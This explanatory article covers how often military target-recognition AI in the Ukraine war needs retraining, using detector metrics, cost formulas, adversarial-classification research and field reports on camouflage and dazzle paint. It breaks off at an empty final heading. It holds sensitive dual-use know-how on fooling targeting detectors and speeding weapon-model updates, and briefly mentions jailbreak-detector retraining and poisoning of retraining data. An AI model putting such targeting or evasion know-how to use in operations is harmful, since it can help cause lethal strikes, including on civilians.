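# How often military targeting AI must be retrained, and whether that work still needs human engineers

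## How a targeting model works and why it goes out of date

A target recognition model is a program trained to find and classify objects, such as vehicles, in camera, thermal or sound data. Both sides in the war in Ukraine use such models, some to search drone video for enemy equipment and some on board the drones. A model can only draw on its training examples, and an opponent can make those examples misleading by repainting a vehicle, covering it with a net or putting a dummy in its place. Someone then has to retrain the model, which means updating its internal numbers using new examples.

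The number of people needed to keep a targeting model current affects who can hold coercive power, because those people can refuse to do the work. A government or faction that needed only a handful of loyal staff would depend on the consent of far fewer people than one that needed hundreds of engineers.

### What a detector learns and what it returns

Most target recognition models for images are object detectors. They are trained on pictures in which people have drawn a box around each object of interest and labeled it, for example as a tank, truck or howitzer. The detector is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic that uses millions of adjustable numbers called weights. For each picture, it computes its own boxes and labels. The training software measures how far these are from the human ones and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands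 of times. The final weights reflect whatever patterns separated the classes in the training pictures, not rules that a person wrote, such as "a tank has a turret".

Most teams start with a detector already trained on a large civilian collection, such as Microsoft's COCO set of 328,000 everyday images, and continue training it on their own pictures, which engineers call fine-tuning. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) needed only 360 photographs, 24 for each of 15 types of military vehicle, to turn a general detector into one that detects those vehicles.

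For each new picture, the detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score ranks the boxes from most to least certain, but it is not a reliable probability. More or fewer than 80% of the boxes that score 0.8 may be correct.

### The confidence threshold and average precision

A detector gives each detection a confidence score, and the user sets a threshold and discards everything below it. Suppose a set of aerial photographs contains five tanks, and a detector returns eight boxes with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20. The boxes at 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.45 are on tanks. The other four are on a tractor, a hay bale and two patches of shadow, and the detector missed the fifth tank.

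| Threshold | Boxes kept | Tanks found | Tanks missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.40 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 67% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 50% | 80% |

Precision is the share of kept boxes that are right, and recall is the share of tanks that the detector found. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.40 finds two more tanks but adds two false alarms. Lowering it to 0.10 adds only false alarms, and no threshold recovers the fifth tank. An analyst who checks every box by eye can tolerate a low threshold. If a weapon acts on the boxes without a check, each false alarm may lead to a strike on the tractor.

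Retraining reopens the choice of threshold, because new weights produce new scores. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting dangerous rip currents off beaches, chose a separate threshold for every version of every model, using images set aside for that purpose.

Average precision (AP) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold moves from the top of the list to the bottom: AP = ∫ p(r) dr, where p(r) is the precision at recall r and r runs from 0 to 1. In the example, precision is 100%, 100%, 75% and 67% as each of the four detected tanks enters the list, and the tank without a box counts as zero, so AP is the average of the five values, 68%. Researchers usually then average AP over all classes of object.

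AP counts a box as correct only if its class is right and it overlaps the human-drawn box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The loose version of AP requires an overlap of at least 0.5, while the strict version averages results over cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested civilian-trained detectors on military footage, and the best model scored 29.3% on the loose measure and 15.9% on the strict one. Some scores were poor because the human-drawn box included a tank's barrel and the detector's box stopped at the hull, which made the overlap too low even though the detector had found the tank. AP is therefore a good way to compare two models on the same images but a poor guide to how many targets a unit would miss.

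### Where the models run, and what last-mile guidance decides

Some of these models run in analysis centres. *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?*, from UNITED24 Media, reports that Ukraine's unmanned systems produce more than 50,000 video streams a month. The defence ministry's Avengers platform searches such video for Russian equipment. The ministry reported in 2025 that Avengers could identify about 70% of the equipment and detect an object in 2.2 seconds. The 70% figure measures recall and is hard to judge without the false-alarm rate.

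Other models run on a chip inside the drone. In *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study of practice in 2024 by the Washington think tank CSIS, Ukrainian firms describe modules smaller than a bar of soap that combine a chip, software and sometimes a camera. The size of the chip limits the size of the model, which reduces accuracy. Liezenga and colleagues found that larger versions of a detector generally outperformed smaller ones. Ukrainian developers recover some of the accuracy by giving each model a narrower task. The Avengers team found that several small models, each for the footage of a particular kind of drone or satellite, did better than one comprehensive model. However, a single new camouflage net may then put many models out of date instead of one.

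On small attack drones in Ukraine, the usual form of AI is last-mile guidance, onboard software that steers the drone to a target the pilot has chosen. The pilot marks an object on the video screen, and the software flies the final approach, even if jamming (radio interference) cuts the link. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares the basic version to the focus tracking in an ordinary camera. A tracker that only follows a patch of pixels doesn't classify objects, so new paint matters little, though shadows and tree cover can break the lock. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells vision modules for about $70, has added software that recognises the target as it passes through shadow. This makes the lock steadier, but it also makes the guidance depend on training examples again.

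On a few drones, software also chooses the target. Ukrainian analysts found no parts for operator control in Russia's V2U drones, and observers have seen them select targets independently, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Its operators had sent it towards the station, and onboard software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, picked the final target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which cites *New York Times* reporting. The drone failed to get round a building and never reached the tanks. In autumn 2025 Kyiv Independent still described full autonomy as well out of reach. An out-of-date model does the most harm on drones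 that choose their own targets, because no pilot looks at the target before the strike.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. It makes detectors less accurate because they can learn features of the background along with those of the target. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stood on green fields in summer, some of the weights may respond to the field as much as to the tank, and the score drops when snow covers the ground.

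Many shifts happen without the enemy trying to hide, such as when the season changes, a unit buys a different camera, or the front moves from farmland into a city. In early 2022 the Avengers team trained its first models on footage from fixed cameras along Ukrainian roads. Then Russian forces withdrew from the north, traffic on those roads stopped, and the team had to work with drone video, which showed vehicles at different angles and sizes. The old models became much less useful within months.

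Adapting a model to one setting can also make it worse in another. When Liezenga and colleagues fine-tuned their best detector on drone images of Chinese cities, its loose AP rose from 18.7% to 25.8% on aerial military footage but fell from 29.7% to 21.9% on ground footage. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so location may explain part of the gap.

Opponents cause some shifts deliberately, using nets, branches, decoys and paint (including dazzle patterns, which break up a vehicle's outline). Stein and colleagues tested a detector that had seen no camouflage in training. Its strict AP was 86.6% on ordinary photographs and 56.8% on 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles. Foliage lowered the score most (to 54.1%), followed by netting (60.4%), because both cover the vehicle's edges and outline. Multi-spectral camouflage, a covering meant to defeat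 several kinds of sensor, changes the surface but leaves the shape visible. The detector scored 75.4% on it, although that test included only four vehicle types. Most of the photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle was easy to see, and camouflage mainly reduced the detector's ability to tell one vehicle type from another. The 30-point drop therefore does not measure how many fewer tanks the detector would find from the air.

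Decoys cause a different kind of error. An inflatable tank is built to look like the real tanks in the training images, so a detector can correctly apply what it learned and still be wrong. Training on more pictures of netted tanks will teach a model about nets, but more pictures of inflatable tanks help only if something in the image distinguishes them from real ones.

Deliberate changes in how targets look can require repeated retraining, whereas a team can photograph winter conditions once and use the pictures every year. An opponent can see which vehicles survived and alter the rest to match. CSIS says Ukrainian engineers retrain frequently on new operational data because of decoys and camouflage.

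### The retraining pipeline

The retraining pipeline is the series of steps that leads from new footage to an updated model: collecting, selecting, labelling, training, testing, releasing and monitoring. The retraining delay is the time from when something new first appears to when an updated model is running in the field.

Collecting examples can take up much of that delay, because something new has to appear often enough to provide them. Zvook is a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by sound. CSIS reports that when a new type of drone appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to gather enough recordings to train on.

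The next step is to select footage, since most of it is irrelevant to any one model. Avengers lets approved companies filter the ministry's collection by features such as flight altitude, camera type and resolution, then train models on the selected footage inside a protected system.

Then people label the selection. The ministry did not have enough staff for this, so volunteers and private teams helped. To keep their work consistent, the Avengers team wrote common rules on questions such as whether the box around a tank includes the barrel. Software can draw some of the boxes. Stein and colleagues used an open-vocabulary detector, which looks for objects named in a text description, to place boxes on their computer-edited pictures. People then checked the results and corrected false or missing boxes.

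Training mostly takes computer time, but someone has to interpret the results. Stein and colleagues trained every version three times from different random starting points, and the scores on ordinary photographs typically varied by two or three points between runs, so a two-point improvement in a single run may be luck. A model for a small chip must also be shrunk, for instance by storing each weight with fewer digits. This can reduce accuracy, so the smaller model needs its own test.

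A model has to be tested on current images that it has never trained on. The Avengers team keeps a separate validation set in which the same tank appears in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind an anti-drone net. Stein and colleagues, by contrast, acknowledge that they used uncamouflaged photographs to choose which saved version of each model to keep. This favours the version that performs best without camouflage.

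Release can be quick where the devices are connected. Zvook's team, for example, updates all its stations remotely. Monitoring after release then guides the next update. In Ukraine's live video system, human operators still did most of the classifying and logging in 2024, so they could notice when the software missed a tank.

For the engineers who run the pipeline, this amounts to seven jobs:

1. Notice the failure, and establish that the targets have changed and that the cause is not fog, a faulty camera or a broken link.
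2. Choose data: which footage shows the new thing, and how much of the old footage to keep beside it.
3. Set labelling rules, including rules for doubtful cases such as a burnt-out tank or a suspected decoy.
4. Train and shrink the model until it fits the device.
5. Test it on the new conditions and the old ones, and set the confidence threshold.
6. Release it, which includes deciding that it is good enough and keeping the previous version in case it is not.
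7. Repair the pipeline when the pipeline itself stops fitting the work, as it did for the Avengers team when its road cameras no longer had anything to film.

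## What theory says about how often to retrain

Retraining takes work, but delaying it reduces accuracy. The best interval between updates balances the two, and a short calculation shows how much that interval changes when automation reduces the work per update.

### The cheapest interval

Let c be the cost of one retraining. Suppose that a model loses nothing on the day of its update and that its daily losses then grow by d every day. The losses are missed targets and wasted drones, valued in the same unit as c, for example one engineer's working day. Over an interval of T days they add up to dT²/2, which averages dT/2 per day. The retraining itself costs c/T per day, so

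cost per day = c/T + dT/2

The first term shrinks as the interval gets longer, and the second grows. The sum is smallest where its slope, −c/T² + d/2, is zero. This gives the best interval:

T* = √(2c/d)

Inventory planners have long used a formula of the same form to decide how much stock to order at a time.

With c = 8 and d = 1, the best interval is √16 = 4 days, and the unit spends 2 a day on retraining and loses 2 a day to ageing. If automation cuts c to 2, the best interval falls to 2 days. Each update then costs a quarter as much, but daily spending on retraining only halves, to 1, because the unit updates twice as often. The more frequent updates also keep the model more accurate, which cuts the losses from ageing to 1 a day.

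A government that cared more about needing fewer engineers than about accuracy could keep the old interval of 4 days. Retraining would then cost 0.5 a day, a quarter of the original amount, but the total cost would be 2.5 a day instead of the minimum of 2. If an opponent raises d to 4 while c stays at 2, the best interval is one day and retraining again costs 2 a day, as it did before automation.

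Errors in c and d add fairly little to the daily cost. With c = 8 and d = 1, retraining every 2 or 8 days costs 5 a day, only a quarter more than the best interval. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) recommends working with rough figures, then doubling and halving them to see whether the decision changes. In its business example, retraining costs about $1,000, including four hours of an engineer's time and an allowance for the risk of a worse model. Stale forecasts cost $500 a day, so retraining pays if the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days.

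d can be small when nobody is trying to fool the model. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) recommends retraining models that forecast daily data about every 21 to 30 days, though never retraining was best for some of the data series.

### An opponent who changes in steps

An opponent who puts a new kind of net on every vehicle in the same week causes a sudden drop in accuracy, which the first formula does not describe. Suppose that the opponent changes something every τ days and that the retraining delay is L days. In each cycle the model is out of date for the first L days and current for the rest:

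share of time current = 1 − L/τ (zero if L exceeds τ)

If each update arrives 7 days after the opponent changes, the model is current 83% of the time when changes come every 42 days and 50% of the time when they come every 14 days. If changes come every 7 days or faster, the opponent has already changed again by the time each update arrives.

An out-of-date model may still be useful. For example, a model that finds 80% of targets when it is current and 50% when it is out of date finds 75% on average if it is current five-sixths of the time, and 65% if it is current half the time.

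In this setting the opponent determines the number of retrainings, one for each change, so daily spending is c/τ. Automation that removes three quarters of the work in each update therefore saves three quarters of the engineers' time, compared with half under the first formula. How many people automation frees depends partly on whether targets drift slowly or change all at once.

The delay has five parts:

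L = collection + labelling + training + testing + delivery

Suppose a 7-day delay consists of 3 days of collection, 1.5 of labelling, half a day of training, 1.5 of testing and half a day of delivery. Even if automation made every step after collection instant, the delay would still be 3 days.

| Opponent changes every | Share current, 7-day delay | Share current, 3-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 42 days | 83% | 93% |
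| 28 days | 75% | 89% |
| 14 days | 50% | 79% |
| 7 days | 0% | 57% |

The gain is largest against a fast opponent, but the 3 days remain. If training needs n usable examples and cameras record r of them per day, the wait is n/r days. At six sightings a day, the 24 photographs per vehicle type that Stein and colleagues used would take four days to collect. More computing power does not increase the number of netted tanks that pass a camera. More drones would raise r, and software that searches all the footage can catch sightings that people miss. A method that learns from fewer examples lowers n. But if an opponent brought in a new drone every two weeks, the week that the Zvook team needs for recording would alone hold the share at 50%, however fast the other four steps were.

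Labelling is easier to shorten. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) studied detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot break its rules. A detector retrained on its own verdicts, with no human labels, kept up with new attacks as long as it was retrained often enough. With monthly retraining it caught 95.6% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, while a detector retrained on true labels kept its original performance. The method relies on a first model that already labels most new cases correctly. A target detector that mistakes an inflatable tank for a real one would add that error to its next training set.

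### Fixed schedules and alarms

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and the correct outputs. It can be abrupt, gradual or recurring, where old conditions come back. An obvious policy is to monitor the error rate and retrain when it rises. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared two triggers of this kind with a fixed schedule in 3,933 simulated runs. Each run had a limited number of retrainings, and each retraining took time to finish and release.

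Retraining on a fixed schedule usually worked better than retraining when an alarm signaled a change. In the runs on artificial data where the model stayed frozen between retrainings, the scheduled model was right 70.3% of the time after an abrupt change, compared with 61.8% and 61.4% for the two alarm-driven models and 48.9% for a model that was never retrained. The schedule's lead over the alarms was wider under gradual change. One alarm reacted to random noise and used up most of its retrainings before the real change came, and the other often missed slow changes. When conditions switched back and forth, the alarms did slightly better than the schedule, though the difference may be due to chance.

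Dasari also found that a slow pipeline can cause half of the scheduled retrainings to be skipped. In one setting, retraining was scheduled every 500 steps, but each run took 520 steps to finish and release. No new run could start while another was in progress, so every second one was skipped. A team that plans weekly updates with an eight-day pipeline has the same problem.

These simulations used a simple linear classifier, and the right answer arrived immediately after every prediction. Under that condition, models that learned from each answer as it came needed no retraining. A drone unit may find out days later, or never, that it hit a decoy. Late or missing answers weaken alarms based on the error rate more than they weaken a schedule, because a schedule doesn't depend on the error rate.

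An alarm also ignores the price of retraining. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add up the cost of all retrainings and all mistakes over a period, and they count staff time, data cleaning and the risk of releasing a new model as part of the price. Their method forecasts how accurate the present model and its possible replacements will be, then chooses the cheaper course. They also prove an upper limit on the number of worthwhile retrainings in a period of H months:

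number of retrainings ≤ H − √(a/g)

Here a is the cost of one retraining divided by the monthly cost of a model that is always wrong, and g is the most accuracy that one more month of data can add. If a = 1 and g is one percentage point, at most two retrainings a year are worthwhile. If new camouflage means that a month of fresh data can add 30 points, the limit rises to ten. The limit is loose and mainly useful for identifying cases where retraining is not worth considering.

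*RCCDA* (2025), which the research offices of the US Navy and Air Force helped to fund, gives a rule for when to update a model that provably keeps computing use within a fixed limit. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) measures how stale a model is by the questions users ask it, so a change in data that nobody asks about is not a reason to retrain. By the same logic, a new paint scheme on one front need not trigger an update for units on another.

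### Opponents who react to the model

The formulas treat the opponent's pace as a given number, and most work on concept drift assumes that change happens independently of the model. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) objected that in many fields the data change because of the model, and gave camouflage against aerial surveillance as one example. They described a game in which a spammer looks for the cheapest alteration that gets a message past the filter, and makes it only if it costs less than the spammer gains when the message gets through. A camouflage net costs far less than a tank, so by that test nearly every tank is worth covering.

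Their standard filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 harmless words to each message, it missed all 481. They then built a filter that assumed the spammer would always choose the easiest disguise. It missed 93. This filter needed no examples of disguised spam, because the researchers calculated what the disguised messages would look like. In principle, then, a side that can predict its opponent's next move does not have to wait for examples of it.

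The prediction assumed that both sides knew each other's costs and that the spammer knew the filter exactly. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter by probing it. An army that changes its camouflage is in a similar position to that attacker, since it never sees the weights of the model that found its vehicles.

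When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds, it never settled. They trained each new filter on the latest round alone. Once a filter began counting the words spammers added as signs of spam, the spammers dropped them. Those words then appeared only in legitimate mail, so the next filter counted them as signs of legitimate mail, and the spammers started using them again.

Dalvi and colleagues also wrote that such classifiers would "always require regular human intervention", because opponents are resourceful and unpredictable. They made this judgement in 2004 and did not test it. One job they had in mind for people was adding new features for the classifier to measure, which neural networks now learn from the data. Their stronger argument is that opponents are unpredictable, which better software does not change.

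In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) modelled prediction as a Stackelberg game, in which the learner moves first and the opponent sees the finished model before reacting. They trained spam filters on samples from the oldest 4,000 emails in each of four collections and tested them on later emails in date order. Their best filter beat an ordinary one in 69 comparisons and lost in 6. The advantage nearly vanished on the one collection that covered only about three months, and on another it shrank as the training set grew. Training that allows for the opponent's reaction can therefore slow the decay, reducing d in the first formula. If it cut d to a quarter, the best interval would double. This training works only to the extent that the opponent behaves as modelled, and a rational spammer is easier to model than an army that uses whatever netting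 it has.

### Measured decay in malware detection

Malware detection has the best public record of what happens to classifiers over years of deliberate evasion. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) re-tested two published detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious. It scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. The detectors scored 91% and 83% when training and test apps came from the same mixed pool, but 58% and 32% when they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following two years.

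They then measured how much human labelling it took to recover the loss. Each month the better detector selected the apps it had classified with the least confidence, people labelled them, and the researchers retrained the detector. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 apps a day, and the middle column below converts the labels into working days at that rate.

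| Apps labelled over two years | Days of labelling | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 58% |
| 709 | 9 | 71% |
| 3,589 | 45 | 78% |
| 7,189 | 90 | 80% |
| 17,989 | 225 | 82% |
| 71,988 (every app) | 900 | 82% |

Nine days of work over two years recovered more than half of the recoverable loss, and labelling every app worked no better than labelling a quarter of them. If target recognition behaves the same way, a few well-chosen labels could remove the need for a large labelling staff. But even full monthly retraining did not restore the original 91%. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) again found that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

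Later collections of apps cover longer periods. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained malware detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on apps from as late as 2025. Their best detector scored 97.5% on apps from the training years, 59.5% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47.2% on apps from 2018 onwards. The share of malware it missed rose from 1.7% to 50.5% and then 64.1%, but its false alarm rate stayed below 3%, so a user who judged it by false alarms would not have noticed the decline. Drone operators could have the same problem, because they see the objects a detector marks but may never learn of the tanks it missed.

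Most of the loss came in the first few years, so the interval formula, which is based on steadily growing losses, fits only the early part of the decline. Once losses have levelled off, waiting longer doesn't make the model worse. Retraining is then worthwhile only if it costs less than the losses it prevents before the new model has decayed too.

Combining several kinds of evidence did not stop the decay. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) described 858,859 apps by their code, their behaviour when run and the structure of their function calls. A detector that combined all three scored 92.6% on apps from its training period, 39.7% across a short time gap and 47.9% across a longer one. A detector that used only the code scored 91.6%, 40.3% and 35.7%, so the combination helped substantially only across the longer gap. Adding a thermal camera or a microphone to a targeting system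 may likewise not make retraining unnecessary.

This rate of decay does not apply to vehicles. Malware writers can alter a program for almost nothing, but a tank has to keep its gun and tracks. Some of the decay also happens without an opponent, because legitimate apps change whenever Android does.

### Where war breaks the assumptions

Opponents change at irregular intervals. An opponent who changes twice, 4 days apart, and then not for 24 days still averages one change every 14 days. With a delay of 7 days, the model misses the first change but is current for 17 of the 28 days, or 61%, compared with the 50% that the formula gives. This holds only if the team can work on both changes at once. If it has to finish the first update before starting the second, the share drops back to 50%. Spare capacity therefore helps when change is uneven, and so far that has meant having engineers with little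 to do between changes.

Old tricks return, as they did in the spam game. That can help the side that retrains, because it already has examples and doesn't have to wait for new ones. With a 7-day delay and a 14-day cycle, the share of time the model is current rises from 50% to 75% if half of all changes are returns to tricks it can still detect. But retraining does not guarantee that a model will still detect old tricks. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a mathematical study of attackers and defenders, assumes that a defence never loses protection it has already gained, but it warns that a system can begin to fail an old test that is still on file. The detector that Liezenga and colleagues adapted to aerial pictures got worse on ground pictures. A team that wants to benefit from returning tricks has to keep its old footage and test every update against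 it.

Several changes can also happen at once. Different brigades use different nets, and a new decoy may appear in the same week as a new drone. If three kinds of change each follow an independent 42-day cycle, a model that is current on each 83% of the time is current on all three only 58% of the time. It also needs three times as many retrainings. Dalvi and colleagues left the case of several opponents to future work.

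Finally, most of this research assumes that no one has tampered with the training data. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), a study of detectors for network intrusions, notes that an adversary could steer the next model by manipulating the data that trigger or feed automated retraining, but its experiments do not include such an adversary. The researchers' safeguard still kept harmful updates from going into service when they flipped up to 40% of the labels in their checking data at random, but an enemy who plants decoys does not choose them at random.

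## What field reports say about the speed of adaptation

The formulas require field figures for how often an opponent changes something and how long an updated model takes to arrive. Officers, manufacturers and journalists have published many figures on the pace of change in Ukraine, but nearly all describe whole products, such as drones and radios. Only one is about retraining a recognition model.

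### How long a battlefield technology lasts

The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025) reports that in 2022 a new battlefield technology in the war stayed in service for about seven months before something newer replaced it. That period fell to five or six months in 2023, three or four months in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025. The figures come straight after comments from Lyuba Shipovich, who runs Dignitas Ukraine, a non-profit that helps the Ukrainian army with technology, but the article does not attribute them to Shipovich or explain how anyone measured them.

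Speakers at an electronic-warfare conference in late 2023 gave a period about a third as long as The Strategist's figure for that year. Air Commodore Blythe Crawford, head of the Royal Air Force's Air and Space Warfare Centre, said that a team releasing version 1.1 of a product had eight weeks to produce version 1.2. Captain Iaroslav Kalinin, a Ukrainian reserve officer and technology entrepreneur, said that every drone in the presentation would be obsolete within two months, according to Breaking Defense's *‘They’re also learning’* (2023). Some of the gap may come from different definitions, since a drone can go through several versions before units abandon it.

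The conference speakers mainly discussed radio links, which both sides keep moving to new frequencies to avoid jamming. A new frequency makes a radio out of date but doesn't affect a model that recognises tanks. The speakers also had reasons to stress speed, since Kalinin works in new technology and the audience worked on electronic warfare and its upgrades.

Shipovich's own example in The Strategist shows slower adaptation. Dignitas Ukraine invented a mobile drone-repair workshop in early 2023, and certification took nine months, even though the inventors had written the criteria. Nine months is longer than the service life the article gives for any year of the war. The short cycles therefore probably apply to equipment that units adopt without waiting for certification. If a retrained model had to go through the same office, testing and release would take far longer than collecting the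 images.

Changes in appearance that have nothing to do with AI can still put a recognition model out of date, so its developers may have to respond to them too. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general writing for the Lowy Institute, reports that when Ukraine began using drones to intercept Russian drones, Russian units flew their drones higher and repainted them to make them harder for Ukrainian operators to spot. They also studied the interceptors in videos on social media. Ryan calls the Russian response very quick but gives no dates.

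If every new technology also changed what a model sees, a cycle of four to six weeks would mean 9 to 13 retrainings a year. With a 7-day retraining delay, the model would be current 75% to 83% of the time. This estimate is pessimistic because many of the replacements were changes of radio, airframe or control cable, which don't change how a target looks. But retraining could also be needed more often than this, since a crew can repaint a truck much faster than a factory can replace a drone.

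### A week to learn a new sound

The only clear figure for a model comes from Zvook, the Ukrainian microphone network. CSIS reports that Zvook has a false-positive rate of 1.6% and that its detections usually reach the army's shared map within 12 seconds. Each station costs about $500 and combines a microphone, a curved mirror that concentrates sound, and a computer the size of a shoebox. The software first separates possible threats from cars, birds and people, then classifies them by sound, for instance as a cruise missile, a helicopter or a drone with a petrol engine.

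The Zvook team needs a week to record a new type of drone. CSIS doesn't say how long labelling, training and testing take, so the full delay is longer than a week by an unknown amount. If Russia introduced a drone with a new sound every three months, recording alone would leave the model out of date about 8% of the time.

AI that uses a network of microphones is easier to keep up to date than AI that uses a drone's camera. The microphone stations stay in place and connected, so they record the examples needed for their own updates. A small attack drone blows up with its target, and jamming may cut its video before then. A drone's sound is also harder to disguise than a surface, because the manufacturer has to change the engine, the propeller or the way the drone flies.

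The week also depends on how many drones fly past the stations, which covered about 20,000 square kilometres in 2024, roughly 3% of Ukraine. A new type sent in large numbers would fill the dataset quickly. On 7 September 2025, Russia launched 805 Shahed drones and decoys in one attack. A type that appeared twice a month could take much longer to learn, though it would also do less damage.

### Vision models

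CSIS reported that Ukrainian vision models are retrained frequently but gave no interval. It also described ZIR, a Ukrainian kit that adds target recognition to strike drones. ZIR's developers trained its model on publicly available data, and it recognises classes such as infantry, trucks, artillery and tanks. Fitting the kit to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month because every airframe needs manual adjustment, which suggests that the model may not be the slowest part to adapt.

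Evidence from the Russian side is just as imprecise. The Lancet is an attack drone that circles until its operator finds a target. CSIS says in its April 2026 study of Russian drones that the Lancet's neural networks appear to have had further training on larger and better datasets, but it gives no dates. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, from the US Army War College, describes continuous upgrades to the Lancet through early 2026, but lists only better antennas, stronger warheads and improved video transmission. Outsiders therefore can't infer from frequent upgrades to a weapon that its model has changed.

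It has also been hard to improve recognition at all. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locks onto an armoured vehicle, then turns aside at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. At the time, Russian developers were also building drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable. The institute thinks they probably did so to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature.

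Foster, an American official who spoke to DefenseScoop alongside Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that users traditionally send requests to machine-learning developers and wait for a result, which does not always come back as fast as the mission requires. Foster wanted users to be central to building the models. That would speed up the choice of data, since the people who see a failure would also choose the examples to correct it. It would also move some of the engineers' work to analysts, so the total number of people needed might not fall.

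None of these accounts contains a dated log of when each change in the targets first appeared, when a retrained model reached the units, and how many targets the old model missed in between. Such a log would show directly how often the models need retraining. An army has good reason to keep one secret, because an opponent could use it to learn how long each new disguise remains useful.

### Stripes on Russian trucks

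The best-documented attempt to fool targeting models with paint began in late May 2026. Ukraine had stepped up its drone attacks on Russian supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front, using some American-made Hornets. The Hornet's software can flag objects in the video, and once the operator selects one, the drone completes the attack. On 30 May the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported a KamAZ truck with black-and-white stripes, according to Khomenko in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. Other photographs soon showed Ural trucks with white paint all over, including the wheels. The Royal Navy had introduced similar patterns in 1917 so that submarine crews would misjudge a ship's range and course.

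Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that stripes would certainly affect a detector that had not been trained on them. Such a detector could recognize Russian vehicles partly by their forest green color and the "Z" that Russian forces paint on them. De Cubber added that military developers deliberately keep their models narrow, so that a model trained on military buses does not also label school buses as military. Ukraine's targets shared the roads with civilian traffic, so a model that accepted any truck-shaped object would have flagged civilian trucks too.

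Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint might work better than many people realised, but that any one pattern would have a "brief shelf life". Ukraine would have to retrain its classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and Russia could then change the pattern.

Whether Russia or Ukraine wins such a race depends on how many images retraining takes. Suppose a model needs 2,000 images and reconnaissance drones film ten striped trucks a day, each from 20 usefully different angles. Collection then takes ten days. If the 24 photographs per vehicle type that Stein and colleagues used were enough, a few hours of filming would do. Humphreys gave an expert's estimate without citing an experiment. Successive frames from one video are nearly identical, so thousands of frames may contain far fewer useful examples.

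Russia also faces a delay, because it has to repaint a fleet. Nobody has published the number of striped trucks, and on 1 June reporters still mentioned only "several" photographs of them. While such trucks are rare, an out-of-date model loses little recall. If 5% of trucks carry stripes and the model finds 50% of those instead of 80%, its overall recall falls by only 1.5 percentage points. Retraining becomes worthwhile as Russia paints more trucks, which also leaves more of them to photograph.

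RFE/RL suggested that the patterns might already be changing, because newer pictures showed a truck with black-and-white swirls instead of the earlier zebra stripes. But *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) had already shown photographs of both designs on 1 June, two days after the Defense Express report. That is too soon for the swirls to be a response to a retrained Ukrainian model. Different workshops probably painted their trucks differently from the start. Several patterns at once are harder for a model to recognize than a single new one, because training on stripes may not prepare it for swirls. Newdick writes that the number of patterns could be unlimited and that it is unclear how hard this would be to overcome.

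RFE/RL also asked Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme, about the paint. A spokesperson said that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but had "no comment on the specifics". The spokesperson added that a human always authorises the strikes. Brave1 promotes Ukrainian military technology, so it was very unlikely to admit to a problem. The spokesperson confirmed that Ukraine responds in some way, which could mean retraining a model, using a thermal camera or warning pilots.

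### Did the paint work?

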